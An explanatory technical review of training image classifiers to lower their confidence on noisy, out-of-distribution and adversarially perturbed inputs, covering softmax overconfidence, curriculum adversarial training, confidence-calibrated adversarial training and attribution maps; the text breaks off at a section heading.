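# Curricula of progressively perturbed inputs for teaching a model when to express uncertainty

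## Overconfidence on altered inputs and what a curriculum can order

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, and its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts. Neural-network classifiers tend to remain highly confident even when noise has damaged the picture, an attacker has altered it, or it shows nothing on the list. A user who calls in a human only when confidence is low will then miss these cases. One family of remedies trains the network on pictures perturbed by growing amounts, teaching it to give less certain answers as the perturbation gets stronger. Some of these methods also choose what to perturb first by using a map of which pixels mattered most. Nearly all the experiments use small image classifiers, usually tested on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a 28-by-28 grid of grey pixels.

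*Networks with pixels embedding* (2020) reports how accurately an ordinary classifier recognises those digits as more of their pixels are replaced with a meaningless grey value. When each pixel has a 10% chance of replacement, the network classifies 84% of the test digits correctly. Its accuracy falls to 49% at a 50% chance of replacement, 35% at 60%, 22% at 70% and 15% at 80%. Once nothing of the digit is left, guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. The classifier's average confidence should ideally match its accuracy at each step.

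Real classifiers' confidence does not fall this way. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, added increasing amounts of random Gaussian noise to MNIST digits and found that confidence stayed high even at very strong distortion. They scaled confidence so that a clean digit scores 1, so their curve shows relative change but not absolute confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that their digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on pure Gaussian noise. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of noise, so their numbers don't form a single curve, but both show confidence staying high where it should have fallen.

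Confidence also depends on the kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had a mean confidence of 83% on noise with uniformly distributed pixels. The classifier in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) had low confidence on uniform noise but very high confidence on noise whose pixel values followed MNIST's statistics. Confidence also does not always move in one direction as an image changes. In *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks*, Soni, Shah and Moore (2020) rotated a digit 1. A slight turn brought the image near the border between classes and lowered the confidence from 99% to 74%, but at 90 degrees the network classed the digit as a 7, again with 99% confidence.

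### Why ordinary training leaves confidence high

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Because the exponential grows so fast, small differences between logits become large differences in probability. If one of ten logits is 2 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, the confidence is 45%. A gap of 5 gives 94%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.96%. The right confidence for pure noise is 10%, which requires all ten logits to be equal, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them to be.

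Training compares these probabilities with a one-hot label, which puts 1 on the correct class $y$ and 0 on all the others. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then $-\log p_y$. It reaches zero only when $p_y$ is exactly 1, so training keeps widening the correct logit's lead long after the prediction is right. The loss covers only the training images, so two networks that behave identically on digits get the same loss even if they behave in opposite ways on pictures of static. A network's behaviour on static is a by-product of how it extrapolates from the training images.

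Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out where that extrapolation leads for the most common type of network, whose units compute $\max(0,t)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As $\alpha$ grows, the ray $\alpha x$ through an input $x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two rows of $V$ are identical. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires $\alpha$ to grow without bound and pixel values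 are limited to the range from 0 to 1. A milder effect of the same kind does appear on ordinary photographs. When Subramanya and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of one photograph by 0.7, the confidence fell from 92% to 88%, and when they multiplied the original values by 1.3, it rose to 97%.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed early on, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, that the problem also exists within the normal pixel range. They evolved pictures by mutating them at random and keeping each one that scored a higher probability for some class than any earlier picture. For each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that LeNet, a small digit network with an error rate below 1%, classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. They also tried a second encoding, in which a small formula-like network computes each pixel's brightness from its position.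 This encoding tends to produce stripes and repeated motifs, and its pictures reached 99.99% confidence after only a few generations. On a network trained on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), static reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, but the regular patterns reached 88.11%.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier only has to draw borders between classes. The region inside a class's border can be far larger than the part the training pictures occupy, and a picture deep inside that region gets high confidence whether or not it resembles anything. The networks date from 2014, but the explanation concerns their training objective, not their size.

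Softmax confidence can still rank inputs usefully when its level is badly wrong, so researchers measure the level and the ranking separately. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that, on datasets whose classes are easy to tell apart, the predicted probabilities should on average be more spread out for unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel similarly found that, although the 91% confidence reported for noise was misleading as a number, confidence on noise was usually lower than on real digits.

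### The vocabulary of perturbation and doubt

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that are right. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard measure, expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

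An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has added a small perturbation, computed to make the model err. Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $L_2$ norm of 2.8. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

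The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one pulls the image back within the permitted distance of the original. Under FGSM, the many small networks examined in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) give the true class less probability as $\epsilon$ grows. A model can still be confident in this case, because the probability can move to a wrong class. An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly, in what Ledda and colleagues call an over-confidence attack. The perturbation lowers the model's stated uncertainty so that a system accepts an input it should have sent to a person.

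A soft target is a training label that spreads probability over several classes. For example, mixing a one-hot label equally with the uniform distribution over ten digits gives the correct digit 55% and each of the others 5%. Cross-entropy against that label is lowest when the network's output matches it exactly, so minimizing the loss trains the network to be unsure, which a one-hot label does not do. An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the model's output.

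Two further measures, coverage and AUROC, assess how well a model's uncertainty scores separate normal inputs from altered ones. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers instead of rejecting, and it should be high on normal inputs and low on altered ones. AUROC, which needs no rejection threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose a classifier gives four normal digits uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and four altered digits scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. If it rejects everything above 0.25, its coverage is 75% on the normal digits and 25% on the altered ones. The altered digit has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%.

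Dividing all eight scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 81%. But if each score is one minus the confidence, the classifier's confidence is now at least 94% on every digit, altered or not. This is how Hendrycks and Gimpel's network could have a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise and still separate that noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%.

### Inputs, targets and pixels

A training method that uses graded perturbation can put three separate things in order, and descriptions of such methods easily run them together.

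A curriculum can order the inputs over training time, with clean or lightly altered images in the early passes through the data and heavily altered ones later. This ordering alone is a curriculum in the strict sense of a schedule that changes the difficulty of the training inputs. It affects the path that training takes, but it does not by itself teach a network to express uncertainty. Training on increasingly noisy digits with one-hot labels throughout teaches the network to classify noisy digits with full confidence.

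A curriculum can order the target confidence by perturbation strength, so that a digit with a tenth of its pixels replaced gets a fairly sharp label and a digit with nine tenths replaced gets a nearly flat one. This changes what the loss rewards, and it works just as well if the images arrive in shuffled order. The hard part is choosing the scale, because there is no natural unit for equating an amount of fog with an amount of blur. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) applies twelve kinds of perturbation to MNIST, including blur, fog and noise, at ten levels each, with settings found by trial and error. Average accuracy falls from 97.61% at the mildest level to 48.83% at the strongest.

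The right confidence target depends on the classifier as well as the image. *Networks with pixels embedding* compares its ordinary network with one built to resist noise. With half the pixels replaced, the ordinary network classifies 49% of images correctly and the noise-resistant one 78%. Training both toward 49% confidence on such images would suit the ordinary network but make the other far less confident than it should be.

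A curriculum can also order the pixels by attribution, so that the most influential ones are perturbed first. If a tenth of an MNIST image, or 78 pixels, is chosen at random, most of those pixels fall on the empty background and the digit stays legible. The same number chosen by an attribution map can fall mostly on the strokes. That leaves much less to read at the same nominal strength, so the target ought to be less certain.

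These orderings can be used separately, and many methods use only one or two. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (2019–2020) sets the target confidence according to the size of the attack. *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) presents GUIDE, which combines all three.

### Learning the corruption instead of the doubt

Whatever a method orders, a network can satisfy it in at least two ways. It can lower its confidence when the picture holds less evidence for any class, which is the aim. Or it can learn to recognise the training corruption, for instance a scatter of isolated black and white pixels, and lower its confidence whenever that texture appears. Both solutions can have the same loss on the training data. They produce different results on perturbations that were not included in training, which are the ones that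 matter for a defence against attackers.

Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they added fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retrained the network and ran the evolution again. On MNIST, evolution still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the fooling class. People had bred those pictures on a website with the same position-based encoding as the fooling images, and the network had learned the look of that encoding.

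Training on noisy images with their correct labels is similarly specific. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained without noise do poorly on fully corrupted test images, while those trained with it reach a much lower loss. The paper recommends matching training conditions to deployment conditions. That is sensible for a camera with a known fault, but an attacker chooses the corruption after training.

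Hein and colleagues report more encouraging results. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give a uniform output on them. The resulting networks were still highly confident on images only slightly different from the noise images. They then used 40 steps of PGD to search within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the image the network classified most confidently, and trained the network to be less confident on that image instead. After this change, confidence also fell on unrelated image datasets that had not been used in training, but only in some cases on adversarial examples for the original classification task.

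## Target confidence that falls as the attack grows, 2018–2020

Researchers ordered attacks over training time before they graded the labels. They did so within adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training images against the network's current weights and the network then learns to give the perturbed images their correct labels. Writing $\delta$ for the perturbation, $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, training looks for the weights that solve

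$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging change an attacker can make within the budget $\epsilon$, and PGD solves it approximately. The version of adversarial training that became standard, from Madry and colleagues in 2018, uses a strong PGD attack from the first batch.

### Stronger attacks with unchanged labels

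Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, found that a network can overfit to one attack. They trained a network against ten-step PGD on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house-number digits. It classified 88% of images correctly under ten-step PGD, but only 9% under 50 steps and 5% under 100 steps. All three attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, but those with more steps searched more thoroughly within it.

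Their remedy was to train the network in a series of lessons with increasingly strong attacks. They defined an attack's strength as its number of PGD steps $k$, each of size $\epsilon/k$, so every attack had the same total budget. The first lesson used clean images and the second a one-step attack. Later lessons added one step at a time, up to ten on SVHN and seven on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After each pass through the data, they measured the share of validation images that the network classified correctly under every attack so far. When that share had not risen for ten passes, they restored the best weights and moved to the next lesson.

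On its own, the curriculum did worse than plain adversarial training. Each network's score was the share of test images it classified correctly under every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, the curriculum scored 41.09% and plain adversarial training 45.39%. One cause was forgetting. In an SVHN run, accuracy against the six-step attack fell from close to 100% after the seven-step lesson to below 10% by the nine-step lesson.

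Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal shares of all the strengths covered so far. This stopped the forgetting, but the CIFAR-10 network had almost no defence against attacks stronger than those in its lessons, and its score fell to 2.85%. They then rounded every pixel to one of 16 levels before classification, so that many slightly different attacks would produce the same image. Combining the lessons, mixed batches and rounding raised the score to 65.93%. Mixing and rounding without the lessons gave 39.90%, so the ordering contributed, but only in combination with the other two. The full method lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.31% to 88.49%.

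The rounding is a reason to be cautious about these scores. A rounded value does not change when the input changes very slightly, so a gradient-based attack may have no direction to follow even when a damaging perturbation exists. Cai and colleagues note that others had easily broken rounding when it was used as the only defence.

Later work kept the idea of a schedule but disputed Cai and colleagues' measure of attack strength. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that extra PGD steps can overshoot and produce a weaker attack, and it orders training by a direct measure of how close the attack is to solving the inner maximization problem. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduces "friendly" adversarial training, which stops PGD early, near the border between classes, and reports better results than Cai and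 colleagues' best. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), curriculum methods reduce overfitting to the attack, improve accuracy on clean images and shorten training.

None of this trains a network to express uncertainty, because the label stays one-hot at every stage of the curriculum. A network that fits these labels perfectly is fully confident everywhere within the perturbation budget. It gets no training examples just outside the budget, so its prediction there can switch to a wrong class without any drop in confidence.

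### A label graded by the size of the perturbation

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) kept the attacks used in adversarial training but changed the labels. They had circulated the idea in 2019 as *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*. Hein had co-written the study that trained networks to be unsure about worst-case noise images, and CCAT similarly trains them to be unsure about perturbed versions of real images. At test time, the system rejects any input on which the network's confidence is below a threshold.

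Each batch holds 100 images. Half of them stay clean and keep their one-hot labels, which gives the network a reason to go on classifying normal images confidently. An attack perturbs the other half by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

where $f_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The attack thus looks for the highest possible confidence in any wrong class, whereas the attack in standard adversarial training looks for the lowest probability of the right one. The two can disagree. Suppose one perturbation leaves the right class at 5% and each of the nine others at about 11%, while another leaves the right class at 20% and puts 75% on a single wrong class. The standard attack prefers the 5% result, which a system with a rejection threshold would simply turn away. The CCAT attack prefers the 75% result, which might get through.

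The search takes 40 PGD steps. It starts either from the clean image or from a random perturbation whose size can lie anywhere within the budget, and it keeps a step only if wrong-class confidence rises. The perturbation it ends with can therefore be smaller than $\epsilon$, and its actual size determines the label. For $K$ classes the target is

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\text{one-hot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

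An unperturbed image has $\lambda=1$ and a one-hot label. At the full budget, $\lambda=0$ and the label is uniform. The exponent $\rho$ controls how fast the label flattens in between, and Stutz and colleagues set it to 10. With ten classes, a perturbation at a tenth of the budget gives $\lambda=0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, so the true class gets a target probability of $0.35+0.65/10\approx0.41$. At half the budget, $\lambda$ is about 0.001 and the true class gets 0.10, barely more than any other class.

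| Size of perturbation, as a share of the budget | True class's target, $\rho=1$ | True class's target, $\rho=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 96% | 64% |
| 10% | 91% | 41% |
| 20% | 82% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

These targets depend on how far an attacker has changed the image and have little to do with how much evidence for the class remains. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 the budget is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tenth of it is smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit picture. A person would not see a change that small, but it already lowers the target to 41%.

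CCAT sets each target according to the strength of the perturbation, but it does not order its inputs over time. The budget stays at $\epsilon$ throughout training, and small and large perturbations can appear together at any point. It is a curriculum only in the loose sense that it uses a scale linking perturbation to target.

A method from the same months, *CAT* (customized adversarial training, 2020), shares its initials with Cai and colleagues' method. It gives each training image its own budget $\epsilon_i$ according to how much perturbation the image tolerates, and sets the label's uncertainty to $\alpha=c\,\epsilon_i$, where the user picks the constant $c$. The uncertainty therefore grows with the image's assigned budget, whereas in CCAT it depends on the perturbation that the attack actually produced. CCAT also relies on the label becoming uniform at the edge of the budget, which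 CAT's rule does not ensure. Most work on varying the attack strength leaves the label unchanged. For example, *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, a 2025 preprint by Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues, uses a small network to set each image's budget but still trains toward the true class.

### Why the doubt should extend past the budget

Training never shows the network an image perturbed by more than $\epsilon$, so its behavior on larger perturbations depends on how it extrapolates from what it learned. Stutz and colleagues argue that a uniform output is much easier to extrapolate sensibly than a confident one.

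With $\rho=10$ the target hardly changes over the outer half of the budget, where the true class's probability falls from 10.1% to 10.0%. The predictions of a network that fits these labels therefore barely change near the edge of the budget, and nothing in the loss pushes the network to become confident again beyond it. A network with standard adversarial training reaches the edge fully confident in one class. It cannot be right to keep predicting that class in every direction beyond the edge, because some directions lead to images of other classes. The network has to switch classes somewhere, and it can be highly confident on both sides of the boundary.

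A uniform output also does less harm where the extrapolation is wrong. Some blends of a 2 and a 7 are neither digit, and a uniform output is reasonable for them. Stutz and colleagues gradually blended one MNIST digit into another and recorded the predicted probabilities. CCAT's output quickly became uniform and stayed so until the image was close to the second digit, while the adversarially trained network was highly confident throughout. When they perturbed ten SVHN images along attack directions beyond the training budget, CCAT's output mostly stayed close to uniform.

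This argument describes what networks tend to do, without a guarantee. Hein's earlier theorem implies that along almost any ray, the confidence of a network of the usual type eventually approaches 100%. The hope is only that the flat region extends far enough to cover the perturbations an attacker would use on real images.

### A two-point example on accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and Stutz and colleagues use a toy problem to show how graded labels can avoid some of that loss. The problem has only two inputs, both on a line. The input $x=0$ belongs to class 2 and occurs with probability $p_0$, while $x=\epsilon$ belongs to class 1 and occurs with probability $1-p_0$. A classifier can label both correctly, but an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move either point onto the other.

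With $p_0=0.7$ and standard adversarial training on half clean and half attacked inputs, the training examples at $x=\epsilon$ are clean ones with weight 0.3 and label 1, and attacked copies of $x=0$ with weight 0.7 and label 2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the weighted average of the labels at each location, so it gives class 2 a probability of 70% at $x=\epsilon$ and, by the same averaging, at $x=0$. The network therefore predicts class 2 everywhere and is wrong on 30% of clean inputs. For general $p_0$, the error is $\min\{p_0,\,1-p_0\}$, whether half or all of the training inputs are attacked.

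Under CCAT the attacked copies arrive with a uniform label. At $x=\epsilon$, class 1 now gets $0.3+0.7\times0.5=65\%$, and at $x=0$, class 2 gets $0.7+0.3\times0.5=85\%$. Both predictions are right. More generally, the error is zero whenever

$$\lambda(\epsilon)<\min\Big\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\;\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\Big\}$$

which always holds for CCAT's own formula, because there $\lambda(\epsilon)=0$. The attacked copies dilute the clean labels without contradicting them.

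Stutz and colleagues present this as a case where CCAT achieves both accuracy and robustness, but the zero error is for clean inputs. An attacker who moves $x=0$ to $x=\epsilon$ still gets the answer "class 1" at 65% confidence, and no threshold can reject that input without also rejecting the genuine input at the same point. The example therefore explains a gain in accuracy, while the case for robustness has to come from experiments.

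The accuracy gain does appear on real images. With no inputs rejected, CCAT misclassified 10.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training on the same half-and-half mix and 8.3% for a network trained without attacks. On SVHN, CCAT's error rate was 2.9%, slightly lower than the 3.6% for normal training.

### Results on attacks left out of training

Stutz and colleagues trained small ResNet-20 networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 using only $L_\infty$ attacks, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two. They then tested the networks against $L_\infty$ attacks with larger budgets and against attacks limited by the $L_2$ norm, the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values) or the $L_0$ norm (the number of values changed, regardless of how much). They also tested attacks that could rewrite a border two or three pixels wide.

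Different norms allow a perturbation to be distributed differently across an image. An $L_2$ perturbation of size 2, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.036, just over the training budget. The attacker can also concentrate the perturbation on a few values and change those by far more than the training budget allowed.

The CCAT paper set the confidence threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, which gave CCAT a threshold of about 60% on SVHN. The comparison networks could reject inputs in the same way. The reported error is roughly the share of test images for which the clean version or some attacked version passes the threshold with a wrong label. A rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, so an error of 29% does not mean that the network classified the other 71% of the attacked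 images correctly.

For each test image, they ran up to seven kinds of attack, with many restarts, and kept the most confident result. The table gives the error in percent. "Standard" means adversarial training with one-hot labels on half clean and half attacked images. Where two budgets appear, the first is for MNIST.

| Attack at test time | MNIST, standard | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
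|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, training budget (0.3; 0.03) | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $L_\infty$, larger budget (0.4; 0.06) | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $L_2$ (3; 2) | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| $L_1$ (18; 24) | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| $L_0$ (15; 10) | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Rewritten border | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

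On MNIST, raising the $L_\infty$ budget by a third increases the standard network's error from 1.7% to 100%, while CCAT's error rises from 7.4% to 11.9%. CCAT also has lower error than the standard network on every unseen attack in the table, on all three datasets, although on MNIST a network trained only on attacked images has a slightly lower $L_0$ error than CCAT, at 13.9%.

The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. CCAT does worse than standard training against the attack used in its training, and its error is 92.4% when that attack's budget is doubled. The extrapolation argument addresses this larger attack most directly, because the perturbations differ from those in training only in size. CCAT's low confidence generalized better to the other norms than to the larger version of the same attack, but the $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks still succeeded on more than half of the images.

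An attacker who can choose among the unseen attacks for each image succeeds even more often. CCAT's error against that attacker was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Without the doubled $L_\infty$ budget, its CIFAR-10 error fell to 77.6%, while every other method's was at least 93.5%.

The comparison included two stronger forms of adversarial training. TRADES, which explicitly trades accuracy off against robustness, had an error of 43.5% on the CIFAR-10 training attack and 81.0% at twice the budget, both much lower than CCAT's. Its errors were higher than CCAT's on $L_2$ (70.9%), $L_1$ (96.9%) and $L_0$ (36.9%) attacks. TRADES also used a network with about ten times as many weights, which may have given it an advantage. MSD, the other method, trains on $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks together, but with smaller $L_2$ and $L_1$ budgets than those in the tests. Its CIFAR-10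 errors of 88.5% on $L_2$ and 68.6% on $L_1$ were also higher than CCAT's, although CCAT was not trained on either norm.

CCAT's clearest result was on images generated from random noise. Stutz and colleagues started from noise and searched nearby for the image on which the network was most confident, much as Hein and colleagues had done in training. CCAT rejected all of these images on all three datasets, while the standard network accepted between 75% and 100% of them.

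They also tested ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and rotation. CCAT's average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 8.5%, against 12.3% for normal training and 16.2% for standard adversarial training. These averages count only the images that each network accepts. On several noise corruptions, CCAT scored an error of zero because it rejected every image. The adversarially trained network was wrong on only about 15% of the images it accepted, so CCAT was rejecting images that another network could mostly classify. Stutz and colleagues see this as a useful bias toward uncertainty on noise. It could also mean that the network learned to distrust any noisy texture, and the two explanations can't be distinguished using error rates without the matching coverage.

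### Attacks that maximise confidence

A defence based on rejection needs testing with attacks that try to get past the rejection rule. Stutz and colleagues built one from their training objective and ran it for up to 1,000 steps instead of 40. The attack uses momentum, and when a step fails to raise wrong-class confidence, it undoes the step and reduces the step size.

Testing CCAT only with the usual PGD attack, which lowers the probability of the true class, would have greatly overstated its robustness. That attack changed CCAT's prediction on every MNIST test image, but rarely with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the error after rejection was 0.2%. Changing the attack's objective to maximise confidence in a wrong class raised that error to about 7%.

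The measured error also depended on how the attack searched. On SVHN, the adaptive attack starting from the clean image gave an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. Doubling the steps to 2,000 added only half a point. Pooling all the attacks and restarts, 84 in total, raised the error to 39.1%, even though this attack had appeared to converge and the best single run reached only 23.6%. For the standard network, a single run reached 52.1%, close to the pooled 56.0%.

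The best single run against CCAT finds little more than half of the failures that a larger collection of runs finds. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. It is also a reason to read CCAT's error rates as lower bounds, because a better search might well find more failures, and the margin over standard training could shrink.

CCAT's protection comes almost entirely from rejection. With the threshold removed, the adaptive attack made CCAT wrong on 91% of SVHN images and 95% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57% and 61% for standard adversarial training. This happens because the training labels give the true class no advantage over the others near the edge of the perturbation budget, so a tiny change to the input can make a wrong class the most probable. CCAT is therefore useful only where a person or another system can handle the rejected inputs.

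Making the threshold stricter, so that it could reject up to 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, lowered the $L_0$ error on MNIST from 14.8% to 2.2%, but lowered the error under the training attack on CIFAR-10 only from 68.4% to 66.0%. Many of the successful CIFAR-10 attacks evidently had confidence well within the range of normal images.

CCAT's results are less favorable when measured by AUROC. Under the adaptive attack, its AUROC was 67% on SVHN and 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55% and 65% for standard adversarial training. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they count only successful attacks and fewer attacks succeed against the network with standard adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues prefer the fixed threshold because AUROC also measures separation at thresholds that would reject too many normal images to be used in practice.

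They also varied $\rho$, which is the closest the paper comes to testing the grading itself. On CIFAR-10, the error under the training attack fell from 72.4% at $\rho=1$ to 63.0% at $\rho=10$ and stayed there at 12. On SVHN it showed no clear trend, falling from 43.0% at $\rho=1$ to a low of 32.8% at 6 and rising to 38.5% at 10. They chose 10 because it generalised better to unseen attacks. Steeper scales thus did at least as well as gentle ones, and at $\rho=10$ the label is close to uniform for all but the smallest perturbations. The comparison has no run in which every attacked image gets a uniform label regardless of perturbation size, so much of CCAT's benefit may come from having uncertain labels on attacked images at all, and rather little from the gradual slope.

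## Attribution maps choose which pixels are perturbed, 2021–2026

CCAT's label depends on how far an attack shifts pixel values, not on which pixels it shifts. A change of 0.03 in the corner of a photograph flattens the label as much as the same change to the animal in the middle. Several other methods use attribution maps to treat pixels differently. They train a network to give the correct answer under attack rather than to lower its confidence, keep one-hot labels throughout, and measure success by accuracy. They matter for uncertainty because they test whether a map can find the pixels that carry the evidence for a class, which any curriculum that perturbs the most influential pixels first has to assume.

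### Why robust networks have cleaner maps

The simplest attribution map, the saliency map, rates each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the class score. An ordinary classifier's saliency map usually looks like noise. Several groups observed in 2019 and 2020 that adversarial training makes the map sparser and closer to the outline of the object.

A linear classifier shows why robustness and maps might be connected. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, set out an argument that Etmann and colleagues had published in 2019. The classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$, the weighted sum of the pixels $x$ with weights $z$, and those weights are also its saliency map. The smallest $L_2$ perturbation that flips the prediction has length

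$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the map. Take an image of two pixels, $(1,0)$, in which only the first is bright. With weights $(1,0)$, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. With weights $(1,3)$, the image gets the same score, but the classifier now reacts mostly to the dark pixel, and a perturbation of length 0.32 is enough.

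Deep networks satisfy only a weaker version of this. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound under which a linear estimate of a network's robustness is at most the alignment between image and map plus an error term. When the error term is small, a robust network must have an aligned map. The bound does not guarantee that an aligned map makes a network robust, although methods that train the map to gain robustness depend on that implication. The alignment measure also compares the map with pixel brightness, so a bright sky counts as much as a bright animal.

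The sparsity has a separate explanation. To a first approximation, an $L_\infty$ attack such as FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Training against it therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push many small gradients to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives the penalty and reports experiments in which adversarial training lowers the average sum. The penalty explains how many pixels have high scores, but not where they are.

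Santos and colleagues measured how attribution scores were divided between objects and their backgrounds. They trained networks on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes, both normally and with PGD attacks. They then drew masks by hand around the objects in 1,200 images, with equal numbers from three ranges of confidence: below 50%, from 50% to 90%, and above 90%. For each of six attribution methods, they divided the average score inside the mask by the average score outside it. The ratio was higher for the PGD-trained networks with every method except guided backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back through the network. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, the largest change from adversarial training was a drop in the background scores.

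Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found a seemingly opposite result. They added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much accuracy fell in each case. Adversarially trained ResNets were less sensitive to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background, than ordinary ResNets. Santos and colleagues object that this earlier study gives no uncertainty estimates and appears to have tried fewer settings for the adversarially trained networks.

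That objection is not conclusive, because *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports the same effect. Networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks showed it only on RIVAL10, which draws on 20 ImageNet classes, and not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000.

Both results could also be right, because gradient maps measure the effect of tiny changes and the noise test measures the effect of large ones. A network may barely react to a slight change in the background and still fail when noise covers it. A curriculum that replaces or heavily corrupts pixels makes large changes, so a clean gradient map is only indirect evidence that the curriculum will corrupt the right pixels.

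### A shrinking set of pixels

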